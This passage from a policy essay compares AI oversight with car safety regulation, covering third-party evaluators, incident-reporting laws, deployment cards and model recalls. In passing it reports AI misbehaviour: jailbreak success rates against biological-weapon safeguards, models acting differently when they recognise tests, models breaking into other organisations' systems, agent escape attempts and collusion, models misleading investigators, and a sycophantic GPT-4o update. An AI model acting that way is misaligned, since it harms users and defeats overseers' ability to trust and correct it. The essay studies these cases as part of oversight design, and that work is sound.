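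A gap that wide is not due to sampling chance, and it matters to a business choosing an agent. Small differences mean less. The published rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. That low score would mislead a business that needs the agent for the one scenario where it cheats.

Gray Swan reports that attacks seeking help with biological weapons got past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra in 2.9% of attempts and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 6.2%. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance, about 24 attempts would give an even chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once. Someone who got past them would still be a long way from having a weapon.

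The tracker works more like the insurers' crash ratings than like a compulsory inspection. Gray Swan has no power to keep a bad model off the market, and it doesn't see how companies use models internally. It also sells AI security products, so it has commercial interests. But it gives successive releases the same tests, so customers can see whether an update has made a model worse. They couldn't learn this from a single approval before sale.

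### Who picks the inspector?

Independent verification organisations would turn this patchwork into a licensed trade. The government would set the required outcomes, the organisations would decide how to test for them, and each developer would choose and pay its own verifier.

California considered a version of this in 2025, but the bill, SB 813, failed. As first written, it would have had the attorney general license the verifiers and let developers with a certificate use it as a defence when injured people sued. Connecticut is starting with a pilot, but the state's new AI laws took effect only in October 2026, so it is too early to look for results (Lockhart, 2026, *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1*). Under the November text of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers' verifiers would have no binding federal standards to apply and would have to decide for themselves what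 level of safety is enough.

Weil objects that developers would shop for a lenient verifier, and car inspection provides good evidence for this. Victor Bennett and colleagues reported in 2013 that New York garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars in emissions tests, apparently because drivers who failed went to other garages. The garages did this even though they could lose their licences. A certificate that also protected a developer in court, as in SB 813, would make a lenient verifier even more attractive.

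Supporters reply, fairly, that private bodies can hire experts and change their tests faster than an agency can. They also say that the government would supervise the verifiers and could withdraw their licences. That supervision works only if the government rechecks some of the verifiers' work, for which it needs its own experts.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of 473 factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.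 Random assignment would be difficult for frontier AI at present because so few organisations could do the work. A central fund looks quite practical, and the law could require developers to pay into it.

Today's arrangements have neither. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, isn't really independent, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

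METR's published criticisms count against the suspicion that it is lenient with Anthropic, but the complaint that it lacks authority is right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. A garage that finds dangerous brakes can keep a car off the road, whereas METR can only publish its findings, and sometimes not all of them.

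There is also no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The same announcement says that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That is in tension with Anthropic's position that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially.

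California's AI law, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) support this approach in *Trust but Verify* but say the state needs stronger evaluators to make it work.

### When to look again

A car needs repeated inspections because it wears out even if nobody modifies it. An AI model's weights don't wear out, so new dangers arise when someone changes the system or what it does. For example, if a company lets its email-drafting agent also pay invoices, a mistake can empty a bank account even though the model hasn't changed.

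That favours inspecting after a change rather than on a fixed date. A few American states have already done this with cars, inspecting them only when a used car changes owners. For AI, the obvious triggers are further training, new tools or permissions, weaker safeguards and a move into riskier work. As with licences for medical AI, a small update might need only a rerun of stored tests. The developer would also have to log its changes, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had skipped an inspection.

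Annual inspections would often come too late. METR's October review covered the models Anthropic had in July, and even three months is a long time for a company that updates its models every few weeks. But inspecting models only after they change would also miss some failures, because attackers learn. Gray Swan has held 19 public competitions since September 2024 in which people try to break AI models, and it adds the attacks they discover to its tests. A model that resisted every known attack in spring may fail in autumn even if nobody has changed it. Each widely used model should therefore be tested against new attacks every few months, even if no changes have been logged.

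Some checks should also be unannounced, because a developer that has just passed an audit has much the same reason to relax as Liang's truck drivers. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so an auditor should read randomly chosen records of the model's ordinary work as well as its test results. Evaluators based inside the company could do that whenever they liked, provided the company couldn't choose the records.

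## How are crashes counted, and what would an equivalent record for AI contain?

An inspector can find a worn brake, but only crash records show how often worn brakes hurt people. The United States tries to count every fatal crash on its public roads, estimates less serious crashes from samples, and compares both with how far people drive. AI has no such record. Several governments now require developers to report serious incidents, but the American laws probably exclude most of the AI incidents that have happened so far. No one publishes the usage figures needed to turn a count of AI incidents into a rate.

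### From the roadside to the national figures

A crash usually enters the statistics when a police officer fills in the state's crash form, which has more than 100 items on the people, vehicles, road and weather. The officer also writes a short account of what happened. Each state designs its own form, though NHTSA publishes a guideline to keep them roughly alike.

If anyone dies within 30 days of a crash, a state analyst enters it in the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, a national census of fatal crashes that began in 1975. The analyst adds driver and vehicle records to the police report, according to the National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*. For less serious crashes, NHTSA takes a sample of police reports and weights it to represent the whole country. It also has investigators reconstruct a smaller sample of crashes in detail. Other investigators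 study unusual crashes that a random sample would probably miss, which is how NHTSA counted the deaths that airbags caused in the 1990s.

NHTSA's early estimate for 2024 was 39,345 deaths, or 1.20 per 100 million miles driven. For the first half of 2025 it estimated 17,140 deaths and a rate of 1.06. The police rarely miss a fatal crash, so these figures are fairly reliable. But NHTSA has estimated that the police have no record of about 60% of crashes that only damage property and about a third of those that injure someone.

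Manufacturers supply a different kind of record. In 2000, after failures of Firestone tyres had killed many people, Congress required carmakers to send NHTSA regular early-warning reports. These reports, most of them quarterly, cover the number of vehicles built, warranty claims, customer complaints, dealer reports, and claims for damage, injury or death. The National Academies found that in about 2010 nine people screened these reports and more than 30,000 complaints a year from car owners.

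The screeners relied mainly on the owners' accounts. Both sets of data sort problems by vehicle part, but an owner whose car accelerates unexpectedly might blame the brakes, the speed control or the engine. Tick boxes on a form for AI incidents would probably cause the same trouble, so the form should leave plenty of room for a description.

One investigation from that time shows why it helps to have several sources. Corrosion in a connector was giving some cars' stability control a false reading of the steering wheel's position. The car could then brake by itself without showing its brake lights, and pull towards the next lane. Among about 40,000 cars, NHTSA knew of 58 complaints and four crashes, and four crashes would not have stood out among the millions that happen each year. But there were also 2,424 warranty claims for repairs to the connector, equal to about 6% of the cars. NHTSA's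 tests found that the system, which normally detected the fault within a second, could take several seconds to do so. The manufacturer recalled the cars voluntarily.

### Why a count needs a denominator

Annual road deaths in the United States fell by about 18,000, or roughly a third, between 1980 and 2010. Americans drove almost twice as far in 2010, so deaths per mile fell by about two-thirds. In 2020, people drove about 11% less because of the pandemic, yet deaths rose by about 7%. Deaths per mile therefore rose by a fifth, a larger increase than the count alone would have shown.

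Miles driven are the usual measure of exposure, meaning the amount of activity that could have led to harm. For an AI agent, the simplest measure is the number of tasks it completes. Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million tasks in one year and cause 50 harmful incidents, or 5 per million tasks. The next year they complete 40 million tasks and cause 80 incidents, or 2 per million. The number of incidents has risen by 60%, even though the rate per task has fallen by 60%.

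That fall is unlikely to be due to chance, because the counts are large enough that the plausible ranges for the two rates don't overlap. But missing reports could explain much of it. If the company learned of only half the incidents in the second year, the true number would be 160 and the true rate 4 per million.

Serious harm is rarer, and a company that hasn't seen any may want to claim a very low rate. As with safety tests, the highest plausible rate is about three divided by the number of trials without serious harm. The company therefore needs about 3 million tasks without serious harm to say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per million, or about 4.7 million tasks if one serious harm occurs. It must also be confident that it would have heard about any harm.

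### What developers must report

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, since the leading developers operate in all three states. According to the Daily Herald, Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, named cars among the technologies that governments had made trustworthy by adding safeguards.

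The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The definition closely matches the FRONTIER Act's, with a bar of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
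- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) use the same definition. The EU's AI Act uses a broader definition and sets separate rules for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models.

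| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York | The same | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |
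| Illinois | The same | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that one has occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Yearly anonymised summary, the first by January 2029 under the May 2026 amendment |
| EU, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, cut to 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No duty to publish reports |
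| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under a voluntary code) | European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish reports |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Its reporting duty for high-risk systems will have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems start in December 2027.

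*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point and argues that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good argument for collecting reports early, but a weaker defence of the reports these laws require, because their threshold for reporting is so high.

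In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack to California only if the model had also deceived the company in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. Even then, lawyers could have argued over whether the exception for tests applied. The same is true of the four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems. A crash census with a similar threshold would leave out almost every fatal crash in the country.

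The EU's reporting rule for high-risk AI systems works more like the fatal-crash census, since one death is enough to require a report. But the rule covers only the uses listed in the AI Act and AI in certain regulated products, so it probably wouldn't cover a shopping agent that emptied someone's bank account.

### Who can see the incident, and who has a reason to report it

The state laws apply to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that such a threshold can't account for AI agents. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used open-weight models, which anyone can download, to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The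 developer of an open-weight model can't see what happens on other people's machines, so Matias and Zhang want incident reports from every company in the chain between the developer and the user.

Companies also have reasons not to report incidents, since a report may lead to bad publicity, an investigation or a lawsuit. In New York, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones. For them, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. In California, members of the public may also report incidents, using a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. They are unlikely to know about an incident inside a company, though an employee might.

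Even a report filed on time may give officials little information. California requires a form with the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep. Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves the speed, braking and other readings from the last few seconds before a crash. An AI company that deleted its logs after 30 days could meet the reporting deadline and still have no logs for investigators to examine.

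A more useful AI record would borrow from the crash form, but no single organisation has all the information:

| Crash record | AI equivalent | Who usually has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle identification number | Exact model version, tools and permissions | Developer and deployer |
| Driver's condition and actions | Instructions to the AI, and whether a person checked its work | Deployer and principal |
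| Road and weather | The task and the systems the AI could reach | Deployer |
| Event data recorder | Log of the AI's actions and written reasoning | Whoever runs the model |
| Injuries and damage | Harm, and who suffered it | The victim |
| Miles driven | Number of similar tasks completed | Developer or deployer |

The logs are especially important because the AI's own account may be unreliable. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, can give the model a reason to mislead investigators. They say scientists have no reliable way to reduce this problem.

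Outsiders will see little of what the states collect. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the yearly summary must leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise security. If only two or three companies report in a year, a properly anonymised summary may contain almost nothing. Singer and colleagues, who support the law, acknowledge that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort the reports by urgency.

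Splitting the reports between states makes patterns harder to spot. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing them through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. This looks cheap and sensible, but pooling the reports won't help much if very few incidents qualify for reporting.

### Incident databases built from the news

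Volunteers and researchers began counting AI incidents before governments did. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects submissions, mostly based on press articles, that editors check and group. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans news stories for incidents. Stanford University's AI Index used the AI Incident Database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

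That increase doesn't show that AI became more dangerous, because many more people were using it and journalists were writing about it more. The databases also have no exposure figures, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

The press also prefers some incidents to others. A deepfake of a celebrity gets more coverage than a benefits office that wrongly rejects claims, and an error that nobody notices gets none. Stories in English about well-known companies are easier to find when compiling these databases. New kinds of incident also get more coverage than repeats. In 2023, newspapers around the world reported that a New York judge had fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had found several hundred similar incidents in court decisions, and most of them attracted far less attention.

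Press-based databases are still useful for showing that a kind of harm exists. A company about to deploy a customer service chatbot can learn from what happened to others, as an engineer can learn from a single well-described crash. But these databases are a poor basis for judging which kind of harm is most common, or whether any kind is becoming rarer.

### A confidential channel like aviation's

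CSIS proposes a federal database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with a voluntary part and a compulsory one. The voluntary part would copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year, mostly about near misses and mistakes that hurt nobody. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

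AI companies would similarly get confidentiality and some legal protection in return for reports. Congress would need to pass a law to make reporting compulsory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure that companies might otherwise hide. CSIS proposes protecting these reports from freedom of information requests and from use in lawsuits. That protection should cover the report but not the underlying logs, or a company could keep evidence from its victims by sending it to the government.

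The proposal has broad support. A group of insurers and AI researchers recommended the voluntary database, Schwarcz and Wolff want compulsory reporting, and the Brussels think tank Bruegel has suggested a public registry for the EU.

CSIS expects insurers to use the database to estimate how often AI fails, but a voluntary system is badly suited to that because some people report far more readily than others. For this reason, NASA warns against using its own reports to judge how common a problem is. If reports about medical chatbots doubled, the chatbots might have become worse, or hospitals might have started encouraging their staff to report. The compulsory part could supply better numbers for severe incidents, but only if companies also reported how much they used the AI.

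Pilots have a personal reason to report, since they could lose their licence over a violation. AI engineers have no licence to lose, and their company's lawyers may prefer not to report. So the protection offered for reporting would have to be valuable to companies, and probably to their employees too.

CSIS also argues that companies can share AI incidents more freely than cyberattacks, because knowing that a chatbot invented a medical billing code doesn't help a criminal. This is true of ordinary errors but not of a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons, so the database would need to keep reports of such prompts separate.

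### Quarterly deployment cards

Developers already publish model cards, which describe a model and how it did in tests before release. Hadfield and colleagues propose a "model deployment card", published at the end of each financial quarter, that would report what happened afterwards. One part would cover customers' use and might give figures for misuse, attempts to get round safeguards and how many succeeded, cheating by agents, and what people use the model for. The other would cover use inside the company, including agents' attempts to escape, signs of collusion between them, and how long models worked without supervision.

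The cards could supply the denominator that incident laws lack, because developers already know roughly how much people use their hosted models. Some of the information would go only to auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues hope that one company will start voluntarily and others will feel pressure to follow. But the first company to publish its models' escape attempts could look more dangerous than rivals that publish nothing, which might put pressure on companies not to publish.

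Companies that search harder will also find more. Anthropic discovered that its models had entered other organisations' systems only when it went through its old transcripts. A developer that never looked could honestly report zero incidents. A card should therefore say how many records the company searched, how it searched them, and how often the method missed incidents that people had already found by hand. The cards would also need standard definitions, or companies would label the same kind of event differently, for example as an "escape attempt" or a "tool error". They would largely miss open-weight models, for the same reason that incident reports do.

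### What nobody has agreed how to count

A fatal crash is easy to define as one on a public road that kills someone within 30 days, but *AI incident* has several definitions. In 2024 the OECD defined it as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, which would include a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund policy. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers far fewer events, and California's definition of a critical incident covers fewer still. Counts based on different definitions can't be compared. A government could avoid choosing one definition by collecting reports of incidents broadly and grading each incident by severity, as crash records do when they separate deaths, serious injuries and damage.

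Near misses are harder to count. American aviation has a rough threshold, since pilots should report coming within 500 feet of another aircraft, but AI has no equivalent of distance. If every refused request counted as a near miss, a large developer would have millions, and most would show only that the safeguards worked. A better test might be whether the planned safeguards failed and something else prevented the harm. It would be worth recording, for example, if an agent deleted a customer's database and the company happened to have a backup.

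Someone also has to decide whether the AI caused the harm when a person acted on its advice. Federal investigators faced a similar problem when they studied 5,471 crashes from 2005 to 2007. They assigned each crash a "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to it, which was often the last thing to go wrong. They attributed it to drivers in about 95% of crashes and to vehicles in about 2%. If investigators treated AI the same way, they would attribute an overdose to the doctor who followed an AI's advice and prescribed ten times the right dose, and the AI would appear to have caused almost no harm.

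The EU's definition includes harm that an AI causes indirectly, so it could cover the wrong dose. But it can't settle harder cases, such as a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, where nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. American crash statistics avoid this problem by classifying a crash as involving alcohol-impaired driving if a driver was over the limit, whether or not alcohol caused it. An AI record could likewise note that a person had used AI advice, what the advice was and whether they had a realistic chance to check it, and leave the courts to decide who was to blame.

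Exposure may be the hardest of all to agree on, because AI tasks differ so much. In the example above, the rate of harm fell from 5 to 2 per million tasks. Suppose the agents do two kinds of work, making payments and drafting emails:

| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments | 45 incidents in 5 million tasks (9 per million) | 45 in 5 million (9 per million) |
| Emails | 5 in 5 million (1 per million) | 35 in 35 million (1 per million) |
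| Total | 50 in 10 million (5 per million) | 80 in 40 million (2 per million) |

The overall rate fell only because the company's customers sent many more emails, and neither kind of work became safer. Road statistics have the same weakness. Motorcyclists die more than 20 times as often per mile as people in cars, so a country's death rate can fall if its motorcyclists switch to cars. NHTSA therefore publishes separate rates for different vehicles.

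Separate rates for AI would need agreed categories of work, and probably a different unit for each. Airlines often count accidents per flight rather than per mile, because most accidents happen near take-off or landing. For an agent that pays bills, the number of payments would be a sensible unit. For one that runs a company's computers for days at a time, hours of operation might be better, because a single task could include thousands of risky actions. If regulators don't choose the units, each developer can pick the one that makes its models look safest.

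## How does a defect recall work, and can an AI model be recalled?

Crash records and complaints can reveal a dangerous fault in cars people already own. The manufacturer must then offer a free repair, but owners leave roughly a third of recalled vehicles unrepaired for more than a year. An AI developer can correct a model on its own servers in a day, but it can't correct copies that other people have downloaded. No American agency has a general power to make a developer withdraw a model.

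### From complaint to repair

A recall often starts when drivers report a fault to NHTSA. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, the agency reviews every complaint, along with information from manufacturers, the police and the press, and needs no fixed number of complaints to open an investigation.

If NHTSA sees a pattern, it opens a preliminary evaluation. It asks the manufacturer for data on complaints, crashes, injuries, warranty claims and parts sales, and the manufacturer can give its own view of the alleged defect (Autobytel, *All About the Recall Process*). NHTSA then closes the case or moves it to an engineering analysis, in which its engineers may test the part.

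A manufacturer has to recall a car for a defect only if the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The manufacturer usually decides on the recall itself. If it refuses, NHTSA can hear its arguments and order a recall, which the manufacturer can fight in court. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) counts 997 recalls in 2025, of which the agency influenced only 123, but those 123 covered half of the vehicles and equipment recalled.

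| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA | 8 months (a target) |
| Engineering analysis | NHTSA | 18 months (a target) |
| Defect report to NHTSA | Manufacturer | 5 working days after it knew, or should have known, of the defect |
| Letter to owners | Manufacturer | 60 days after the defect report |
| Free remedy | Manufacturer, through its dealers | A reasonable time |
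| Progress reports | Manufacturer | Eight quarterly reports, then three annual ones |

The five-day limit gives companies some leeway. In practice, the five days start when the company's decision-makers conclude that there is a defect, according to the law firm Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, although they can't delay that conclusion once the evidence points to a defect.

NHTSA can miss its own targets by years. In July 2026 it closed a preliminary evaluation, opened in 2022, of 695,000 Teslas that braked unexpectedly, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). An official audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), had already criticised how the agency analysed possible defects.

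### Why so many cars stay unrepaired

NHTSA measures a recall's completion rate after five quarterly reports, excluding scrapped, exported and stolen cars. The average was 73.4% for vehicle recalls begun in 2024, up from 61.5% for those begun in 2021. About 65.8% of the vehicles recalled between 2012 and 2022 were repaired, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026).

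The age of the car makes the biggest difference. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives these rates for recalls from 2018 to 2022:

| Age of the oldest car in the recall | Share repaired |
| --- | --- |
| 0–3 years | 84.1% |
| 4–9 years | 62.6% |
| 10 years or more | 34.2% |

A recall letter can miss the owner of an older car because the car has changed hands, and the letter goes to someone who sold it years ago. Dealers know who owns the newer cars because those cars come back to them for servicing. In one pilot, canvassers going door to door found that nearly half the registration details they had were wrong. Even an owner who gets the letter may ignore it, because NHTSA has no power to make owners repair their cars. Federal law bans dealers from selling a new car with an unrepaired recall but lets them sell a used one.

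Delays also reduce the share of recalled cars that get repaired. Owners have about 67% of cars repaired when the repair is available within 60 days, but only about 45% when it takes a year. Some of that gap is due to the Takata recalls, which combined long delays with old cars.

### Takata: 67 million airbags

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators containing a propellant that breaks down after years of heat and humidity. The propellant can then burn so fast that the inflator explodes and sprays metal at the people in the car. NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States, and at least 400 people there have reported injuries. Nineteen manufacturers have recalled about 67 million of these airbags.

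Honda first recalled about 4,000 cars with Takata airbag inflators in 2008, and the recalls grew for a decade as more inflators turned out to be dangerous. Takata had given carmakers false test data, which it admitted when it pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017. Claims Journal (2016) reported that by December 2016 owners had received only 12.5 million replacement inflators, about 18% of the total needed, partly because different cars needed different parts.

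NHTSA therefore decided which cars should get parts first, starting with older ones in hot, humid places. As a stopgap, some manufacturers fitted new inflators of the same flawed design. A new inflator is less likely to explode than an old one, but owners had to come back later for the final repair.

By January 2021, manufacturers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million Takata inflators, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). The vehicle history company CARFAX counts more than 4.8 million cars that still lack the repair, as reported in Dealership Guy's *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced*.

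EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Eric Green, who runs the fund that compensates Takata's victims, asked every state to require the recall repair before renewing a car's registration. This would reach later owners who don't get the recall letters. It would be harsh on owners still waiting for parts, so states would have to exempt them.

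Manufacturers can also act before anyone is hurt. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million more vehicles with Takata inflators, which contain a drying agent that the earlier ones lacked. None of the recalled inflators had ruptured, but tests and simulations had shown early signs of decay, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026).

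### Tesla: two million cars and no garage

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that the agency investigated Autopilot for more than two years and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that Tesla issued the recall while disagreeing with the agency's findings.

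Tesla sent the remedy over the internet. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts
- stricter demands for attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in two models
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention
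- an optional setting that makes it more obvious to drivers when they have accidentally switched off the automatic steering

About 90% of the cars had the update by the first quarterly report, and 98.8% had it by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A recall of two million cars that depended on garage visits would probably not do as well.

But in April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix was good enough. It had found 20 crashes involving updated cars. When its engineers covered the driver-facing camera, they saw no difference between the old and new software in how the warnings began. The optional setting was off by default on cars already on the road, and a driver could change it while driving. Tesla had also released other updates, outside the recall, that seemed to address crashes NHTSA had raised.

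Twenty crashes don't show that the remedy failed, since it may have prevented others. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage on Autopilot, separately for cars with and without the update, so that it could compare crash rates. The 98.8% is only the share of cars that received the software. If an AI developer reported how many users had received a corrected model, that figure wouldn't show whether the correction worked either.

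### Did recalls crowd out better rules?

Mashaw and Harfst blame the courts for NHTSA's turn from writing standards to recalls. A standard that required new technology was hard to defend in court, partly because the agency also had to devise an objective test for it. In 1972 an appeals court sent back a rule that would have led to airbags, because NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. In a recall case, the agency could point to parts that had already broken. In 1975 another court held that a significant number of failures could prove a defect, even if nobody had identified the engineering cause.

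The harm, in their view, was that NHTSA neglected rules that would have made every new car safer and concentrated on faults in a minority of cars. The history of the airbag suggests how large that harm could be. NHTSA proposed automatic crash protection in 1969, but airbags didn't become compulsory in all new cars until the 1998 models. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017. The courts were only partly to blame for the delay, since the industry resisted the rule and the Reagan administration tried to scrap it.

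Some evidence counts against their finding that recalls have no demonstrable effect on safety. In 2011 the economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva estimated that a 10% higher recall rate for a model cut its accidents by 0.8 to 1.6%, with a larger effect for more hazardous defects. The threat of a recall may also make manufacturers more careful, which a comparison of recalled and other cars wouldn't detect. NHTSA also returned to writing rules, including one in 2007 that required electronic stability control, although many new cars already had it. Recalls are therefore probably worth having, but none of this shows that they made up for the rules NHTSA didn't write.

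An AI regulator could drift the same way, because it is easier to show a court what a model has already done than to prove that a new safeguard will work. This would be worse with AI than with cars, since the first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

### Four ways to recall a model

A developer that finds a dangerous fault has four possible remedies, depending on where the model runs:

| Remedy | What the developer does | What may remain |
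| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict a feature | Blocks certain requests or removes a tool | Ways round the block |
| Return to an earlier version | Puts the old model back | The old model's faults, and harm already done |
| Withdraw a hosted model | Stops running it for customers | Customers with no replacement |
| Retrieve copies | Asks everyone who has the weights to delete them | Every copy whose holder refuses or can't be found |

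xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried the mildest of these in January 2026. Users of the social network X had been getting its Grok chatbot to turn photos of real women into sexualised images. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. In early February, reporters could still get such images from the chatbot in most of their attempts. As with Tesla, the company had announced a remedy before anyone outside could tell whether it worked.

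OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the clearest example of returning to an earlier version. The update, released on 25 April, made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and users posted examples of it praising bad ideas and encouraging people to stop taking medication. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

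OpenAI had the stopgap and the final remedy in place within five days of the release, whereas some Takata owners waited years between the two. It could act this quickly because it had kept the old version and ran the model itself. But nobody required it to report the fault, and no authority checked the repair. It also couldn't undo what had already happened. Someone who had stopped taking medication on the model's advice might not learn that OpenAI had withdrawn that version. This problem is larger with an AI agent, because restoring the earlier model doesn't recover money the agent has paid out or files it has deleted.

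A proper recall would therefore have to notify the people affected. Developers can do this more easily than carmakers, since they usually have a current email address for each account. But they often don't know who their business customers' users are. If a travel company's booking agent runs on a faulty model, the developer would have to warn the travel company, which would then have to warn its customers.

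### The copies nobody can call back

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2. The team removed them about a day later, explaining that it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. Microsoft had acted faster than almost any carmaker could, but other people had already downloaded the weights and they reposted them elsewhere, so the model remained available.

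A carmaker can look for the current owner in the registration records. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no list of the people who hold copies, and many of them got theirs from someone else. The model can run without contacting the developer, so the developer can't switch it off or force an update. The licence may also give people a permanent right to use and modify the weights.

Publishing a corrected version helps careful users, who will install it if they hear about it. Criminals will keep the old one, particularly if the defect is weak safeguards. Unrepaired cars gradually wear out, but a model file can last indefinitely. People may still stop using it when better models appear.

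A recall could still make a dangerous model harder to obtain. The sites that host models could delete it, cloud companies could refuse to run it, and a registry could suspend it, which could deter law-abiding businesses from using it. These measures would work best in the first hours after release. They would also matter for closed models, because the developer can't recall stolen weights either.

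### Who can order a withdrawal?

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit powers to withdraw or recall an AI system. It defines withdrawal as preventing the system's further supply, and recall as getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. The last two options make recall workable for software, since the developer doesn't have to collect anything.

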